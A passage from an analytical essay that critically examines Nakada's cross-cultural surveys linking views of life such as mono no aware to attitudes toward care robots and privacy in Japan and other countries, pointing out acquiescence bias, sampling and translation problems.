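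People who say that they don't worry about illness should be less concerned about falling ill, but Nakada found no significant negative correlation between the two answers. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, pushes every correlation upwards, so it may have cancelled out this negative correlation and hidden others. Rewording half of the statements so that disagreement expressed the same outlook would show how much of the pattern is due to acquiescence.

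### Care robots and *mono no aware*

Nakada later returned to care robots in *Care Robots and Humanity* (2023), written with Ryoko Asai and Iordanis Kavathatzopoulos, his co-authors on *Robots and AI Artifacts in Plural Perspective(s) of Japan and the West* (2021). The 2023 paper uses a 2020 survey of 400 people aged 25 to 44 in the three Tohoku prefectures. The three researchers give no coefficients but report that six statements about robots and self-driving cars all correlated strongly with four views of life: *mono no aware*, concern about lonely deaths, willingness to help old people in a disaster and attachment to local places. They use this to explain why Japanese people are more positive about care robots than Westerners are, arguing that a care robot evokes *mono no aware* because it works selflessly and may break down at any time.

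The survey does not support that explanation. Its only statement about care robots concerns isolation, and agreeing with it means having a negative view of them. If *mono no aware* correlates positively with agreement, as Asai and colleagues report, then people who are moved by fireflies tend to worry more about care robots. Other surveys they cite find Japanese users more positive than European ones, but the paper draws on no measure from those surveys of whether *mono no aware* contributes to the difference.

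They also emphasize one exception, that the importance of smartphones and social media for following events did not correlate with the views of life. They conclude that people form emotional ties with robots but not with phones. The format of the question may explain the lack of correlation. In 2016 Nakada had included the same item in a list from which people picked what mattered in their lives, and only 14.2 per cent picked it. If the 2020 survey kept that format, people's tendency to agree with statements could raise the correlations between the robot statements and the views of life but not those with the smartphone item.

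In 2019, 109 people at Uppsala University in Sweden had completed a similar questionnaire. Only one statement about robots, that giving them the ability to express emotions would prevent cruelty towards them, correlated with all the views of life. Asai and colleagues infer that Swedes are less inclined than Japanese people to see life in machines. But a correlation must reach about 0.19 to be significant at the 5 per cent level with 109 respondents, and only about 0.10 with 400, so a weak correlation of the same size could be significant in Japan but not in Sweden. Asai and colleagues also treated the statements on naming robots and holding memorial services for them as statements about robots in Japan, but as "views of life" in Sweden. The two groups may also differ in their response habits. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (Smith, Vignoles and colleagues,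 2016), a study of 55 cultural groups in 33 nations, describes such differences as a substantial threat to the validity of cross-cultural surveys.

### Asking directly

A team led by Sayuri Suwa, a nursing professor at Chiba University, took a simpler approach. According to the university's *Are We Ready for Robot Caregivers?* (2025), the team asked older adults, families and care workers questions such as "Would you like to use a home-care robot when receiving care yourself?", as well as whether they would use one to care for a relative and which personal data they would share. People under 65 were the most willing to use the robots, and women were slightly more willing than men. People who followed news about robots or wanted to try new ones were also more willing.

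People may be willing to use a robot without trusting it. Some may accept one reluctantly because no human carer is available, and Japan may be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. The respondents may also have been unusually interested in the subject. Chiba University says 4,890 people were surveyed but takes its results from 1,122 potential users and 83 developers, about a quarter of that number. Even so, the questions concern a decision that people might actually face, and the survey included older adults, unlike Nakada's samples of 25- to 44-year-olds.

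The answers on personal data come closer to measuring trust, because they varied with who would receive the data. About 80 per cent of users would share information such as vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40 to 50 per cent would share the same information with robotics companies. Nakada's three statements about privacy do not mention a recipient, so someone who agreed with all of them might or might not share data with a robotics company.

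## Comparisons with Thailand, China and other countries

In *Robots and Privacy in Japanese, Thai and Chinese Cultures*, Nakada used surveys to extend his argument from Japan to Thailand and China. He claimed that attitudes to robots and privacy make sense only in light of views of a good life. This could mean that, within each country, people with certain views about destiny or wealth also tend to have certain views about robots, or that populations with different ideas of a good life feel differently about robots. Testing either version requires asking people about robots and privacy as well as about life.

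Nakada's later tables for China and Thailand contain only the answers about life, so they cannot show whether Chinese or Thai respondents accepted robots more readily than Japanese respondents did. In 2021 Nakada wrote that views of life were correlated with views of robots in China, South Korea and Vietnam. He printed coefficients for Vietnam but not for China or South Korea, and he was still analysing the Thai data.

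### Views of a good life

The next table combines percentages of agreement from Nakada's 2018 article and Nakada's 2020 paper. The Thai, Taiwanese and German respondents were university students.

| Statement | Tohoku 2011 | China 2010 | Thailand 2012 | South Korea 2016 | Taiwan 2014 | Vietnam 2017 | Indonesia 2018 | Germany 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too distant from nature | 78.0 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 86.0 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
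| Wealth corrupts | 87.0 | 86.2 | 65.2 | 67.3 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| People have a destiny | 82.4 | 81.5 | 52.9 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 85.6 | 35.7 |
| Science cannot explain many things | 88.2 | 94.2 | 89.4 | 91.0 | 97.8 | 96.4 | 89.2 | 60.6 |
| Too many selfish people | 80.3 | 93.8 | – | 91.0 | 86.7 | 89.0 | 80.8 | 89.9 |
| Cheerfulness is superficial | 72.7 | 83.8 | – | 83.0 | 58.0 | 86.4 | 78.8 | 40.1 |
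| Kindness comes back to you | 74.3 | 83.4 | 95.1 | 79.7 | 77.9 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 91.5 |
| Disasters are a warning from heaven | 60.2 | 81.7 | 19.7 | 75.3 | 64.1 | 92.7 | 93.6 | – |

Of the eight groups, the Tohoku respondents agreed least that people have become too distant from nature, that too many people are selfish and that kindness comes back to you. If these statements measure a Japanese outlook, one would expect more agreement in Japan than elsewhere.

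Japan and China are almost level on destiny and wealth, but China is 21.5 points higher on the warning from heaven. The Thai students differ much more. Only about half believed in destiny and a fifth in heaven's warning, although nearly all believed that kindness is repaid. *A comparative study on value consciousness and information ethics* (Nakada, 2018) nevertheless reports that preliminary surveys found Seken-type values to be shared in China and Thailand. The Thai answers on destiny and heaven support this poorly. The answer on kindness fits better, but 91.5 per cent of the German students also agreed that kindness is repaid.

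People in different countries probably associate the statement about heaven with different religious ideas. Nakada traces the statement to ancient China, which may explain why so many people in China, South Korea and Vietnam accept it. In the Theravada Buddhism of Thailand, heaven is a place of rebirth, not a power that sends warnings. But agreement was highest in Indonesia, where most people are Muslim and may have thought of a warning from God.

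### Who answered, and in what words

All 141 Thai respondents attended Chulalongkorn University, an elite university in Bangkok. Kitiyadisai writes in *Privacy rights and protection* that political reform and globalisation had sped up the westernisation of urban, educated professionals. Many of the students surveyed could expect to join that class.

The students may have differed greatly from other Thais. In 2021 Nakada gave 85.0 per cent as the Thai figure for the belief that wealth corrupts. Only 65.2 per cent of the students had agreed, so the higher figure must come from his other Thai survey, of 300 adults in 2017. For random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points, less than half the actual gap. Some of the gap may come from the five years between the surveys. Based on the students alone, Thais would seem much less likely than Japanese people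 to hold this belief, but in the later survey the two were almost level.

One cannot correct for this just by assuming that students everywhere are less traditional, because the Taiwanese students' views on wealth and destiny were close to those of the Tohoku adults. The 431 Japanese students Nakada surveyed in 2010 would have been a better match for the Thai students.

The 2010 and 2015 surveys in China covered the same cities and age group, yet agreement with each of the eight statements fell by 1.7 to 9.9 points. As with the similar fall in Tohoku after 2011, the later respondents may simply have been less inclined to agree. Differences of a few points between countries therefore mean little.

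Translation also makes the answers harder to compare. The Vietnamese questionnaire was translated from the Japanese. Researchers often check such a translation by having a second translator put it back into the original language, but Nakada's survey notes do not mention this check. Some statements were also about the respondents' own country. Chinese respondents judged whether there were too many selfish people in China, and Japanese respondents judged the same about Japan, so the answers may reflect the people around them as much as their own values.

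Privacy is even harder to translate. According to Kitiyadisai, Thailand adopted the idea of privacy as a basic human right only recently. It first recognised human rights in a national act in 1999, and had no privacy law when Kitiyadisai wrote. Thai and Japanese respondents could both agree that too much worry about privacy stops friends from speaking frankly, but have different worries in mind.

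### Favours and fireflies in Vietnam

In Vietnam Nakada first tried to rebuild the contemplative factor from Tohoku by combining statements on fireworks and fireflies, destiny, affection for robots and frankness between friends (he counts five statements but names only these four). The alpha was poor, at 0.461. Dropping destiny raised it to 0.509, which implies an average correlation of about 0.21 between the remaining four statements, compared with 0.32 for the Japanese factor. Belief in destiny was almost exactly as common among the Vietnamese respondents (82.3 per cent) as in Tohoku in 2011, which shows that two groups can agree with a statement equally often even when it relates differently to their other beliefs.

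Four statements on favours and personal ties were more consistent with each other, with an alpha of 0.666. One is that it is only human to want to help a close friend get a job ahead of someone more useful to the company, and another is the statement about taking office stationery home. Nakada then merged this factor with the contemplative one and got an alpha of 0.736, almost the same as the 0.737 from Tohoku in 2014. But alpha rises with the number of statements, and if the merged factor included all eight, the average correlation between them was only about 0.26.

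Nakada admits that it is hard to understand, from a Japanese point of view, why favouritism and a contemplative outlook should go together. In Tohoku in 2016, the stationery statement correlated at only 0.087 with the combined factor he used there. Among the Taiwanese students, the statements on favours did not form a single factor at all. He does not decide whether this makes Taiwanese ideas about relationships more "advanced".

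*A comparative study on views on meanings of life* (Nakada, 2023) finds the same mixture with favouritism in China and South Korea and places Taiwan closer to Japan. This is the nearest Nakada's surveys come to showing a distinctively Japanese pattern, but the Taiwanese result depends on 181 students, and Japan would share the pattern with Taiwan. The finding also creates a problem for his definition of Seken, because if Seken depends on exchanged favours, as Naoki Sato thinks, the Vietnamese factor on favours measures it better than questions about fireflies do.

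The following table shows how three Vietnamese factors correlated with some other statements. "Criticism of modern life" combines the statements on wealth, destiny, selfishness and superficial cheerfulness.

| Statement (shortened) | Criticism of modern life | Contemplative | Favours and ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care by robots isolates people | 0.326 | 0.280 | 0.247 |
| Children naturally feel for virtual pets | 0.136 | 0.400 | 0.407 |
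| Posting one's face online is a privacy problem | 0.373 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Talking about one's illnesses or failures brings friends closer | 0.409 | 0.542 | 0.545 |

In Vietnam, as in Tohoku, the contemplative factor includes statements about robots and privacy. The factor on modern life includes neither, so it is a fairer test, and it still correlates with worry about care robots at 0.326. In Tohoku, the same four views correlated separately with that worry, at 0.20 to 0.33. People who are uneasy about modern life therefore tend to be uneasy about care robots in both Vietnam and Japan.

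The column on favours is harder to explain, because favouritism gives no obvious reason to sympathise with a virtual pet. Yet people who would put a friend first for a job were about as likely to sympathise with virtual pets as people who were moved by fireflies. Nakada thinks the two attitudes belong to one Vietnamese outlook, and perhaps they do, but a general tendency to agree with survey statements would also produce nearly equal columns.

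### Mixed correlations in Indonesia

Nakada also printed correlations for 250 Indonesians. The table compares some of them with the 2016 results from Tohoku.

| View of life | Care robots isolate: Tohoku | Care robots isolate: Indonesia | Feeling for virtual pets: Tohoku | Feeling for virtual pets: Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mono no aware* | 0.285 | 0.205 | 0.277 | 0.291 |
| Flowers at an accident site call the victims to mind | 0.309 | 0.158 | 0.145 | 0.160 |
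| Stories of self-sacrifice make one think about life | 0.344 | 0.026 | 0.293 | 0.036 |

Sensitivity to short-lived beauty predicted these answers about as well in Indonesia as in Japan, but being moved by self-sacrifice was a weaker predictor in Indonesia. Its correlation with worry about care robots was 0.344 in Tohoku and practically zero in Indonesia, a difference that chance would rarely produce in samples of these sizes. Its correlation with support for robot rights in Indonesia was slightly negative (−0.128). A fourth view, that awareness of death makes one want to spend each day meaningfully, was significantly correlated with only one of the five robot statements.

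Nakada takes the Indonesian data as a sign that the Japanese "horizon", on which life, death and robots are connected, may exist elsewhere. The data support the narrower conclusion that *mono no aware* is modestly linked with feelings about robots in both countries, while sympathy for sacrifice, which he treats as part of the same outlook, is linked with them only in Japan. The near-zero correlations for sacrifice in Indonesia make it unlikely that the Indonesians were agreeing with everything, so the result for *mono no aware* is more believable than the Vietnamese ones. These correlations would be less informative if almost every Indonesian agreed about sacrifice, because a statement that everybody accepts cannot correlate with anything.

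### A Japanese outlook or a human one

Agreement with *mono no aware*, the most Japanese-sounding item in the questionnaire, was lower in Japan than in every other country for which Nakada reports a figure. It was 69.3 per cent in Vietnam, 60.5 per cent in Sweden and 56.8 per cent in Indonesia, compared with 37.2 per cent in Tohoku in 2016 and 48.5 per cent in 2018. Nakada remarks that the Vietnamese figure was higher than he had expected. In 2021 he added that the Swedes also sympathised fairly strongly with the wish to thank a broken robot or computer after long use.

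The German students surveyed in 2003 were far less likely to believe in destiny than respondents to the Tokyo survey of 2000, the closest in time (35.7 per cent against 79.0). They were also far less likely to think that science leaves many things unexplained (60.6 against 88.3), but more likely to believe in kindness (91.5 against 68.1). On destiny and the limits of science, most of the other Asian samples were closer to the Japanese results than to the German ones.

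Nakada does not consider the outlook uniquely Japanese. He attributes the similarities within Asia partly to common sources such as Buddhism and Confucianism. *Robots and AI Artifacts in Plural Perspective(s) of Japan and the West* suggests that Japanese ways of seeing have "potentially universal connotations", and Asai and colleagues write that the Japanese view of an uncertain world "is not unique to Japan". In his 2023 grant report, Nakada writes that views like *mono no aware* seem peculiar to Japan but also exist elsewhere in Asia and in the West. He urges caution about the West because the Swedish sample was too small.

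Nakada argues that things have both practical and inner meanings, perhaps in every culture, but that Japan is distinctive because its traditions are very sensitive to this and awareness of it is an important part of Japanese identity. The surveys cannot test this claim because they record whether people agree with a statement, not how aware they are of the tradition behind it. A year later, Nakada wrote that Japanese people have inner standards for judging wealth and poverty but are often unaware of them, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim.

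The grant report also argues that views of life determine attitudes to robots, because *mono no aware* must have existed before robots did. This order holds for Japanese culture, but it does not show what shaped the opinions of a particular 30-year-old in Fukushima. And the more widely people share these views, the less these views can explain any difference between Japanese attitudes to robots and everyone else's.

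### Do Japanese people accept robots more readily?

Other researchers have compared attitudes to robots directly, with conflicting results. In *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (2008), Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at an American and a Japanese university. They asked for opinions and also inferred associations from how quickly people sorted words and pictures. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups associated pleasant things more strongly with humans and weapons more strongly with robots. They concluded that history, economics and government policy might explain Japan's use of robots better than attitudes do.

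In *Perception of an Android Robot in Japan and Australia* (2014), Kerstin Haring and colleagues had people in both countries meet an android, a robot built to look human. The Australians viewed it more positively than the Japanese did.

However, Asai and colleagues cite two studies of care robots as evidence that Japanese users are more positive than European ones: a 2020 questionnaire study in Finland, Ireland and Japan, led by Sayuri Suwa of Chiba University, and a 2018 comparison of care staff in Finland and Japan. These findings can all be correct, because meeting an android in a laboratory is different from getting help at home. They also predate robots that could hold open-ended conversations.

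Practical need could explain much of the Japanese enthusiasm for care robots. Asai and colleagues note that Japan promotes them because it has too few care workers and faces legal obstacles to recruiting them abroad. They also cite a 2015 government white paper in which Japanese people expected more of care robots as they grew older and care became a real concern, while younger parents tended to avoid using robots to raise and teach their children. A shared cultural outlook would not obviously produce that difference between generations. The word "robot" may also mean different things in Japan and Sweden, since the robots that Swedish health and social services have introduced are mostly software that handles routine tasks.

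In a 2022 talk, *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and robots"), the philosopher Makoto Kureha of Yamaguchi University criticised writers who praise "techno-animism", the tendency to see life or spirit in machines, as an excellent attitude peculiar to the Japanese. Kureha concluded that this position lacks grounds and could have undesirable consequences for society. Nakada is open to animism as a line of research but thinks it explains too little. In his 2016 data, gratitude for a mother's chapped hands correlated with views on self-driving cars, and Nakada doubts that a belief in spirits could explain this.
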